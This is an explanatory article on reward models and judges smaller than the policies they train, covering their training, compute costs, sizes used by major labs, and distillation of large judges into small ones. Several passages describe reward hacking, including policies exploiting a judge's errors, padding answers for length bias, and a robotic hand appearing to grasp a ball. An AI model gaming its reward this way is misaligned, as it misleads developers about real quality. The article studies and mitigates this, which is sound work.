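# Reward models smaller than the policy they train: distillation, lost accuracy and exploitation

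## What a reward model does, and what it means for it to be smaller

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For arithmetic, a short program can score each answer by comparing it with the right one. But most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, and people cannot grade every answer that a training run produces, so the grader is usually a second language model, called a reward model. It often has far fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network) than the model it grades. Developers often train it to reproduce the judgements of a larger grader, a procedure called *reward model distillation*.

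The *policy* is the language model being trained. A *judge* is any model whose scores serve as the policy's reward. A *reward model* is the simplest kind of judge. It learns from preferences and outputs one number for an answer, without writing any reasoning. The *size ratio* is the judge's parameter count divided by the policy's.

### From ranked answers to a judge

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they optimise the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

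*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI followed these steps on a large scale to train its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's dataset yielded many more comparisons than prompts. To make the reward model, the team took a language model, removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word, and had the network output a single number instead. The largest policy had 175 billion parameters and the reward model had 6 billion, a size ratio of about 0.03. The team said it used the smaller reward model because this saved a lot of compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

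The training itself rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a difference of zero gives even odds. Training then minimises a loss, which for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

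$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1, which makes the probability that a rater prefers A about 0.73. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the difference, with diminishing returns. At a difference of 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the difference and eventually reverses it. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

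Raters often disagree. Any two of the InstructGPT labellers who produced training data made the same choice about 73% of the time. The formula can partly account for this. If 73 raters out of 100 choose A, the loss over all hundred is lowest when A scores almost exactly 1 higher than the alternative, so a well-fitted difference in scores reflects how divided the raters are. But the disagreement also means that no reward model, whatever its size, should be expected to predict individual choices with close to 100% accuracy.

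### Optimising the policy against the judge

The simplest way to use a judge is *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the answers they keep, and Lambert reserves the term "rejection sampling" for this fine-tuning.

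The usual measure of how far any optimisation method has moved a policy from its starting point is the *KL distance* (Kullback-Leibler divergence). It is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. The unit is the nat, and zero means that the two policies are identical. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the distance for best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.8 nats for sixteen samples, 5.9 for a thousand and about 10 for sixty thousand. Past the first few samples, each further nat requires nearly three times as many answers, so best-of-n never moves the policy very far.

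Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. In *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, the policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token (a word or piece of one) what score to expect. PPO makes tokens more likely if the score is higher than the estimate and less likely if it is lower. It stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. The InstructGPT value function started as a copy of the reward model, so a larger reward model would have meant a larger value function. This was partly why the instability of the 175-billion-parameter reward model worried the team.

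Developers often add a penalty to the reward for moving away from the starting policy:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model had seen in training. The second purpose matters a good deal when the reward model is small and was trained on a narrow sample. According to Lambert, though, many developers who adapted this code for training on reasoning tasks have turned the penalty off.

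*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) drops the value function, which saves memory. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their average is 3 and the training signals are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. If four equally good answers get 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.05 from an imperfect judge, the signals are exactly the same. Lambert describes the general effect: dividing by the standard deviation inflates the signal on prompts whose scores hardly vary. When a small judge cannot tell the answers apart, its noise can therefore affect the policy as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

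### A large model in place of human raters

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a developer would like to know when a higher score stops meaning a better answer. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarising policies against the same reward model, optimising each harder than the last, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after heavier optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. This is called *overoptimisation*, where further training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. The usual cause is *reward hacking*, in which the policy learns outputs that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

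Measuring how optimisation against a reward model changes the quality of a policy's answers is expensive with human labellers, because small differences take many labels to detect and the measurement must be repeated throughout optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this *gold model* to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. On these comparisons they trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one small model at a time and scored its answers with both that model and the gold model. The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. An experimenter can follow the whole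 curve because the gold scores require no further human labelling.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the set-up with openly available models, using a gold judge of 7 billion parameters, training judges of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and a policy of 1.4 billion. They note that experimenters usually make the gold judge much larger than the training judge to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. In one version, they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often, while a gold judge's labels are always consistent.

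Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a more balanced design from the AI company Anthropic, which split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. Comparing the two scores should expose errors specific to one half of the data, but it shows little about the effect of size because the two reward models are equally large.

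It is less clear how much of this carries over to real people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that the experiment captures the mismatch between the judge and the labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. In one well-known case, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. A gold judge trained on such choices would score answers that only look right as if they were right.

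They also warn that reward models may resemble one another too much, and the summarisation data give this concern some support. On one set of summaries, the 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameter reward models that Stiennon and colleagues built agreed with each other 78.8% of the time, but with individual labellers 65.8% and 70.8% of the time respectively. Part of that gap is expected. Individual labellers are noisy (they agreed with one another 68.6% of the time), so two decent approximations of the average view would agree more with each other than with any one person. The models agreed more often with the pooled verdict of several labellers, at 71.0% and 72.5%, but this is still below 78.8%, though the samples are small.

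The test on length is harder to explain away. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, while the smaller reward model scored it higher 63.6% of the time and the larger one 66.0%. If the larger model were the gold judge and the smaller one the training judge, both would give undue credit to a policy that padded its summaries. Gold-judge experiments therefore probably make the small judge look better than it is in this respect.

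### Smaller, weaker, and weaker than the policy

"A small judge" can mean a judge with few parameters, a judge with little skill at the task, or a judge with less skill than the policy it scores. People easily confuse these meanings. The first two coincide in the gold-judge experiments, where Gao and colleagues drew all their judges from one model family and, when they varied size, trained them on the same data, so the smaller judge was also the weaker one. The third meaning is still separate, since the policy in that comparison had 1.2 billion parameters and the largest training judge had 3 billion.

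Outside such experiments, size is a poor guide to skill. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In the summarisation work, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate examples. These models write answers rather than judge them, but training can also compensate for size in a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling its training data raised it by about 1.1. If both trends hold, a reward model half the size could recover the lost accuracy with roughly three times as many training comparisons.

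Model age does more to weaken the link between size and skill, because newer models tend to be more capable for their size. Suppose a developer is training a two-year-old policy with 70 billion parameters. It solves 60 out of 100 problems on a mathematics test, and training will raise that to 75. The developer can choose from three judges. The *capability gap* is the policy's score minus the judge's.

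| Judge (invented) | Size ratio | Problems the judge solves | Gap at the start | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, as old as the policy | 0.11 | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| 8 billion parameters, new | 0.11 | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| 180 billion parameters, older than the policy | 2.6 | 50 | 10 | 25 |

The two small judges have the same size ratio to the policy, but only one is weaker than the policy at the start. The largest judge is weaker than the policy throughout. The new small judge matches the policy on the first day but is weaker by the last, because the policy improved and the judge did not change.

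Even this table is a simplification, because solving a problem and recognising a correct solution are different skills. A reward model outputs only a number, so it cannot answer the test questions. The fair comparison is between how often the reward model picks the better of two answers and how often the policy would do so if asked to judge. A developer therefore has to measure the capability gap on the task at hand and cannot infer it from a model's name.

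The number of parameters still affects how much memory and computing time the judge needs for every answer it scores. To find out how small the judge can be before the policy trained on it gets worse, a sensible test is to train the same policy for as long against a larger judge and have people or a trusted gold judge compare the two results.

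## Choosing a size: what judging costs and which sizes are used

How much a developer saves by using a small judge depends mostly on whether the judge writes text. A reward model doesn't, but a *reasoning judge*, which many developers call a generative reward model, writes out its reasoning before giving a score or verdict on each of the policy's answers. Some developers also ask it for several verdicts on the same answer and average them or take a majority vote, which multiplies the amount it writes.

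### Counting the operations for one answer

A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token it reads or writes. This computation is called a *forward pass*. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work as the forward pass.

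A policy with 70 billion parameters needs 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 operations, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴, to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. Training on that answer takes another 4.2 × 10¹⁴. If the developer penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, a copy of the starting model must also read the answer, which adds 1.4 × 10¹⁴. These steps total 7 × 10¹⁴ operations before any judging.

| Judge | Operations per answer | Share of the policy's cost |
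|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 2% |
| 70B reward model | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 20% |
| 7B reasoning judge, eight verdicts of 1,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 18% |
| 70B reasoning judge, one verdict of 1,000 tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 40% |
| 70B reasoning judge, eight verdicts of 1,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 180% |

The general formula is short. If $s$ is the size ratio, $L$ the length of the answer, $k$ the number of verdicts and $w$ the length of each verdict, then

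$$\text{judge's share} = \frac{s}{5}\left(1 + \frac{k\,w}{L}\right)$$

For a reward model $k$ is zero, so even a judge as large as the policy adds only a fifth.

These figures exclude the prompt, the extra computation that attention requires in long texts, and any repeated training on the same answer. They also depend on the judge reading the answer once and reusing that work for all eight verdicts. If it rereads the answer for each verdict, the 180% becomes 320%.

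The biggest simplification is to assume that reading a token costs as much as writing one. A model can read all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but it writes one token at a time, and the hardware has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each one. API prices give a rough idea of the difference, though they cover more than computing. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written. If writing a token did cost six times as much as reading one, the 7B reward model would cost 1% as much as the policy, the 70B reward model 10%, and the 70B reasoning judge with eight verdicts 490%.

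Saving compute is therefore a strong reason to shrink a reasoning judge but only a weak one to shrink a reward model. By the simpler count, replacing the 70B reward model with a 7B one cuts the combined operations of policy and judge by 15%. Replacing the 70B reasoning judge that gives eight verdicts with a 7B one cuts them by 58%.

A developer can also save money by asking for fewer verdicts. Lail and Markham had judges pick the best of four answers to each of 1,753 questions by scoring every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 picked correctly 71.7% of the time with a single score per answer. Averaging eight scores raised this to 81.5% and cost five times as much. The cheaper GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% with eight scores, at 1.2 times the cost of the single GPT-5.4 score. Most of the improvement came from the first three scores. In the worked example, going from eight verdicts to three would cut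 the cost of the 70B reasoning judge from 180% to 80%.

Part of that improvement comes from the marking rule, which counted a tie for first place as an error. Averaging eight scores cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%, so the judge may not have become ten points better at telling good answers from bad. Breaking ties still helps in training, since GRPO gives answers with equal scores the same signal.

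Taking many votes can cancel out the compute saved by using a small judge. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges and took a majority vote over 32 verdicts. Doing this while training the 70B policy, at 1,000 tokens per verdict, would add about 75% to the policy's compute, nearly four times what the 70B reward model adds.

Large commercial judges can be too expensive even without votes. *R-Align* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to check the reasoning of smaller judges on a benchmark, but considered the model too expensive for reinforcement learning, which queries the judge far more often.

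### Memory, waiting and the value function

A reward model occupies memory even while idle. At two bytes per parameter, a 7B reward model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. A 70B reward model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two processors, which a team with a fixed number of them could otherwise use to generate more answers. For many teams, this use of memory probably matters more than the 20% in the table.

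Waiting for scores is a problem mainly with reasoning judges. The policy cannot learn from an answer until its score arrives. If the judge takes as long to write its verdict as the policy took to write the answer, the policy's hardware sits idle unless the developer uses it for something else, such as generating the next batch of answers with a slightly outdated policy. A small judge writes faster, and the developer can run more copies of it on the same hardware.

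The added compute is larger if the developer uses PPO and, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, starts the value function as a copy of the reward model. Running and training the value function takes about eight operations per parameter for each token. The reward model takes another two, for a total of ten, the same as the policy takes for generation, training and the reference pass. The two networks' compute, as a share of the policy's, therefore equals the size ratio, which is 10% at 7 billion parameters and 100% at 70 billion.

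The value function also needs much more memory than a frozen judge because it is being trained. Training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, since gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights must be stored along with the weights themselves. A 70B value function therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes. GRPO doesn't need this memory because it has no value function.

### What OpenAI and Meta chose, and why

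OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a value function of the same size, for every InstructGPT policy it trained with PPO. The policies had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so the reward model was 4.6 times the size of the smallest policy and about 3% of the size of the largest. People usually cite InstructGPT as the classic case of a reward model much smaller than its policy, which is accurate only for the 175-billion-parameter policy.

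According to an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 175B reward model had the potential to predict the labellers' choices better, but the team used a 6B model to save computing and avoid unstable training. By the count above, a 175B reward model and value function would have doubled the operations for the largest policy, while the 6B pair added about 3%. This count leaves out the ordinary text that OpenAI mixed into some of the policy's training. Using a single reward model also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

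The appendix also reports a more direct test from preliminary experiments, in which 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and "led to equally strong PPO models". If that held generally, there would be little reason to use a larger judge. But the appendix gives no figures for this comparison, and OpenAI had trouble training the large reward models, so the comparison doesn't show what a well-trained 175B judge would have achieved.

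Small reward models remained the convention for some time. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the reward model as usually much smaller than the language model and repeats the warning that very large reward models can be unstable to train. Instability now seems to be less of an obstacle. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter reward model with reinforcement learning, and that its accuracy rose steadily on two public benchmarks and an internal test. The comparison with InstructGPT is loose, because NVIDIA's model was a reasoning judge and was not needed as the starting point for a value function.

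Meta was more concerned that its reward models have the same knowledge as the policy, because a mismatch could lead them to favour hallucinations, meaning fabricated claims in the policy's output. For its Llama 2 chat models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, it trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), both started from checkpoints of the chat model.

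This argument is about where the judge comes from rather than its size, since a developer could start a small reward model from a small chat model of the same family. But the smaller model presumably retains less of its training data, so only a judge about as large as the policy fully addresses Meta's concern. Meta also found that larger reward models were more accurate when trained on the same amount of preference data, and that accuracy had not levelled off. In the worked example, having two 70B reward models score every answer would add 40% to the policy's cost, a noticeable expense that a developer who shares Meta's concern could reasonably accept.

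### Policy and judge sizes in 2025 and 2026

Many recent open models are *mixtures of experts*. Such a network contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. The number of operations depends on the active parameters and the memory depends on the total, so a single ratio between the sizes of the reward model and the policy can't describe both.

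NVIDIA's judges are larger than its policies. Nemotron 3 Nano has about 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, and its judge is Qwen3-235B-A22B, which NVIDIA trained further on human preferences. NVIDIA also released a judge of that size with *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Nano's successor, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which NVIDIA built on Nano's base model, is about the same size as Nano (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

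According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that a program cannot easily check. Instead, the policy itself judges answers using written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it both to judge and to answer.

CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model for the e-commerce company Shopee, is at the small end. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes the model as "hundred-billion scale", and its judge has 8 billion parameters. The table also includes a research experiment from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), in which the policy and judge are the same size.

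| Policy | Policy's parameters, total / active | Judge's parameters, total / active | Size ratio, total / active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | hundred-billion scale | 8B / 8B | below about 0.1 by total | *Each Prompt Matters* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B / 13B | the policy itself | 1 / 1 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T / 49B | the policy itself | 1 / 1 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
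| Qwen-30B-A3B (experiment) | 30B / 3B | 30B / 3B | 1 / 1 | *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120B / 12B | 235B / 22B | 2.0 / 1.8 | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30B / 3B | 235B / 22B | 7.8 / 7.3 | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |

Six rows are too few for a survey, but they show that a judge can no longer be assumed to be smaller than its policy. All the judges here are also reasoning judges, for which a larger size adds a lot of compute. NVIDIA says it uses one because reasoning judges generalise better than reward models trained on the Bradley-Terry formula and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. This doesn't explain why its judge is so large.

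Availability may be part of the explanation. A developer training a 30B policy can download a much larger open model and turn it into a judge. DeepSeek, with a policy of 1.6 trillion parameters, would have had trouble finding a larger open model. The size ratio then depends largely on the policy's size, as it did when OpenAI used one reward model for policies of different sizes.

NVIDIA's choice of judge required a lot of compute, so the training procedure limits the number of comparisons. The Nano policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compares answers two at a time. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons per prompt, which NVIDIA considered too compute-intensive for large groups. Instead, it arranged the answers in a circle and had the judge compare each one only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. Each answer's basic reward is the average of its scores from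 the two comparisons it appears in.

Even comparing answers in a circle takes a lot of judging. If answers and verdicts are all 1,000 tokens long, each comparison takes over four times as many operations as everything the policy does for one answer, and comparing every pair would take about 33 times as many. The real ratios are probably lower, because Nano often reasons at length before answering and the judge reads only the final answer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a training run that used a judge built on the same Qwen model but went back to comparing every pair to get a higher-quality training signal.

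DeepSeek's arrangement saves memory, because one set of weights can both write and judge answers, but it does not save operations. A single verdict as long as the answer still adds about 40% to the operation count, before counting the model's training as a judge. The judge can also improve along with the policy, whereas a frozen judge would fall behind. DeepSeek also claims that scoring becomes highly robust and needs few human annotations. However, a model judging its own answers may miss the errors it made when writing them.

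CompassMax's judge is closer to the low-compute design that the arithmetic supports. The developers trained it on general preference data and 19,000 e-commerce examples, then froze it before the policy's reinforcement learning began. When a reference answer is available, the judge compares the policy's answer with it and gives a reward of 1 if the policy's answer is at least as good and 0 otherwise. That requires one comparison per answer, however many answers the policy writes to the same prompt.

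Still, when the policy is a mixture of experts, a small judge can save much memory but only a modest amount of computation, because the policy uses only some of its parameters on each token. An 8B judge that uses all its parameters on every token would have about 3% as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 62% as many active parameters. Writing one verdict as long as the answer would add about 25% to the policy's computation.

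Some developers don't have to choose a reward model size for certain models. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super with reinforcement learning from human feedback but skipped this stage for the smaller Lightning, whose reinforcement learning uses only tasks with verifiable rewards.

Outsiders cannot work out the ratio of judge size to policy size for closed models. Lail and Markham note that the developers of these models do not publish parameter counts, so they use prices as a stand-in for computing cost and capability. GPT-5.4 nano costs about a twelfth as much per token as GPT-5.4, which suggests that it is much smaller but does not establish by how much. Price lists also cover only the models a company sells, which may not include the judges it uses in training.

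## Distilling a large judge into a small one

Distillation means paying for a large judge only once, before training the policy. The large judge, or *teacher judge*, labels a fixed set of answers, and a small judge learns to reproduce those labels. The small judge then scores every answer the policy writes. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) estimate that having GPT-5 check 7,000 answers costs about $15. At that rate, the 73,000 labels they used to train a small judge would cost about $160, while using GPT-5 to score a million answers in every training run would cost about $2,100 per run.

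### From prompts to a tested judge

Chang and colleagues built a small judge, How2Judge, to score how-to instructions. It reads a goal, a reference procedure from a web page and a procedure written by a model, then checks the model's procedure for critical failures, meaning faults that would stop someone from reaching the goal. For example, one model's procedure for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to decide whether to buy it.

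Before collecting labels, a developer needs a question on which people agree and a teacher that answers it as people do. In early trials, human annotators' agreement about what was critical was only 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better instructions and a screening test raised agreement to 0.59 on whether a procedure contained any critical failure, but agreement on where the first failure occurred was only 0.31. The team therefore used the yes-or-no verdict and compared five large models' verdicts with the majority verdict of three annotators on 200 procedures. Agreement ranged from 76.5% to 83.0%, and the team chose GPT-5, which agreed most often, as the teacher.

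The distillation prompts should resemble those on which the policy will train. The answers should come from weak models as well as strong ones, because a small judge that has seen only a strong model's answers may not recognise a weak model's mistakes. The policy also changes during training, so answers from a single snapshot soon become unrepresentative. Chang and colleagues collected answers from fourteen models, ranging from 1-billion-parameter checkpoints to closed commercial models. They used GPT-5 to label the answers, then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on the labels for three passes through the data.

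The test must use answers that the small judge has not seen, so the team removed from the training data anything that overlapped with the 200 human-labelled procedures. Overlap can be large even in well-known datasets. Hong, Yu and colleagues (*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, 2026) cleaned HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of human preferences, and found that about 918 of its 1,553 validation examples were exact copies of training examples, so a judge could have scored well on those by memory alone. For a judge that will serve as a reward, the most useful test answers come from a policy partway through reinforcement learning.

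### What the small judge can copy

The large judge, or teacher, can supply a hard label saying which of two answers is better, a probability, a numerical score or written reasoning. Suppose the teacher assigns a 60% probability to answer A being better than answer B, and let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ be the difference between the small judge's scores for the two answers.

A hard label records only that the teacher chose A. The loss is the usual one for a reward model:

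$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

A soft label records the probability, $p = 0.6$:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

| Small judge's difference, Δ | Probability it gives to A | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

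When the teacher is 60% sure that one response is better, the soft-label loss is lowest where the small judge's scores for the two responses differ by 0.41, which makes it 60% sure too. The hard-label loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes the small judge to be far more confident than its teacher. In practice, similar pairs with opposite labels limit the difference, but the hard label for this pair is the same as if the teacher had been 99% sure.

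If a teacher is 60% confident that response A is better than B, and that confidence is accurate, B is better in 40 out of 100 such pairs, yet all 100 hard labels favour A. Human labels lose less information because disagreements between raters preserve some of the uncertainty. A developer can imitate this by drawing the teacher's label at random, with a 60% chance of choosing A. Over many similar pairs, the small judge learns the same probability as it would from soft labels, but with more noise.

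When the teacher is a reward model, the logistic function of the difference between its two scores gives the probability that it prefers one answer to the other. With a prompted language model, the developer can read the probability of the verdict token or ask several times and count the verdicts. It helps to ask with the answers in both orders. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, gave judges pairs of equally good answers and swapped the order. Qwen2.5 14B changed its verdict on 40% of the pairs and OLMo 2 13B on 94%. A single hard label on such a pair may reflect little more than the order of the answers, whereas an average over both orders would be close to 50%.

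A developer who has the teacher's scores can fit the small judge to their difference, $\Delta_T$:

$$L_{\text{score}} = (\Delta - \Delta_T)^2$$

For a teacher that uses the Bradley-Terry formula, 60% confidence means a score difference of 0.41, so fitting the difference sets the same target as the soft label. It also avoids copying the arbitrary constant that such a teacher may add to all its scores for a prompt. But squared error puts much more weight on pairs where the teacher is very confident. If the teacher gives one answer a 99.9% probability of being better and the small judge gives it 99%, their score differences are 6.9 and 4.6, and the loss is 5.3. If the teacher gives 60% and the small judge 50%, the loss is only 0.16. The soft-label loss has the opposite emphasis, because the size of its gradient with respect to the score difference equals the gap in probability, which is 0.009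 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. This emphasis seems a better use of a small network, since the first error hardly affects which answer wins.

For written reasoning, the small judge learns to predict each token $j_t$ of the teacher's critique from the prompt and answers, $z$, and the tokens before it:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p(j_t \mid z, j_{<t})$$

GPT-5 wrote annotations of this kind for How2Judge, listing each failure with a description and the steps involved. A single critique ending in a verdict for A still doesn't show how uncertain the teacher was. To convey that uncertainty, the developer would need several critiques of the same pair, with about six in ten favouring A. Developers would need to test whether the reasoning makes a small judge accurate enough to justify the extra compute.

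### Agreement with the teacher and with people

On the 200 human-labelled procedures, How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the human majority 80.5% of the time. Agreement with GPT-5 shows how faithfully How2Judge copies it, including its mistakes, while agreement with the majority shows how accurate it is, if the majority is taken as correct. GPT-5 itself agreed with the majority 83.0% of the time, so a perfect copy of it would also be 83.0% accurate by that standard.

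Because every verdict is yes or no, these percentages also determine how the errors overlap. How2Judge and GPT-5 disagreed on 19 procedures, and on each of them exactly one of the two matched the human majority. GPT-5 matched the majority on 166 procedures overall and How2Judge on 161, so GPT-5 was right on 12 of the 19 and How2Judge on 7. How2Judge therefore avoided 7 of GPT-5's 34 errors and repeated the other 27, which make up most of its own 39 errors.

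A developer who tested How2Judge only against GPT-5 would miss all 27 shared errors and count the 7 improvements as faults. The comparison with people covered only 200 procedures, so a split of 12 to 7 could easily be chance, and it is unclear whether distillation reduced accuracy here. Chang and colleagues also left out procedures that require specialist knowledge, on which an 8-billion-parameter model would probably fall further behind its teacher.

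How2Judge then served as the reward for training policies of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the judge was never smaller than the policy. After 1,000 training steps, the policies' success rates on a separate set of procedures had risen by 10 to 13 percentage points. The gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers. Gemini is the more informative check, since GPT-5 was How2Judge's teacher and shares most of its known errors.

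The policies also received a reward for matching the length of the reference procedure. Without it, their answers grew to 1.34–1.53 times that length and their How2Judge scores rose by a large margin, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the extra length.

### Learning from the small judge's own critiques

A small judge trained to copy the teacher's critiques learns to continue the teacher's text, but when it scores the policy's outputs it has to continue its own. After an early mistake, such as misreading a line of a proof, it may be in a situation that the teacher's critiques never covered. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by training the small judge on critiques it writes itself, with the teacher evaluating every token.

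Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, applied the method to reasoning judges. The judge in training, called the student, reads a prompt and two answers and writes a critique with a verdict. The teacher then reads the critique and computes, at each position, the probability it would have given to every possible next token. The basic loss is the average KL distance from the student's distribution, $p_t$, to the teacher's, $q_t$:

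$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

Each token the student wrote gets the signal $\log q_t - \log p_t$, limited to a fixed range, where $p_t$ is the probability the student gave the token and $q_t$ is the probability the teacher gives it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the signal is +0.6 and training makes the token more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verdict would give every token of the critique the same signal, depending only on whether the verdict was right.

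The method requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, and it requires access to the teacher's token probabilities. This rules out most teachers available only through an API.

Su and colleagues used distillation to merge several judges into one of the same size. They trained separate 7-billion-parameter teachers for mathematics, code and safety, then distilled all three into a student built on the same base model. Training one judge on the mixed data with reinforcement learning had worked less well, because improvement in one area could undo progress in another. Averaged over twelve benchmark subsets, the student scored 79.5%, compared with 79.1% for the teachers, each tested in its own area, and 65.5% for the base model.

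The student beat its specialist teachers only on safety, although the paper describes it as surpassing them. With a second base model, it trailed the specialists on all four main benchmarks. The fairer conclusion is that one judge can come close to three specialists while using a third of the memory. The loss doesn't require the student to be as large as its teachers, but the results provide no evidence that a smaller one would work.

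Two of the design choices would also matter for a smaller judge. Mathematics accounted for 63% of the tokens in the student's critiques, so it dominated the average loss. The team corrected for this, and removing the correction lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. They also showed the teachers written criteria that the student never saw. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points but lengthened the finished judge's average critique by about a quarter, from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

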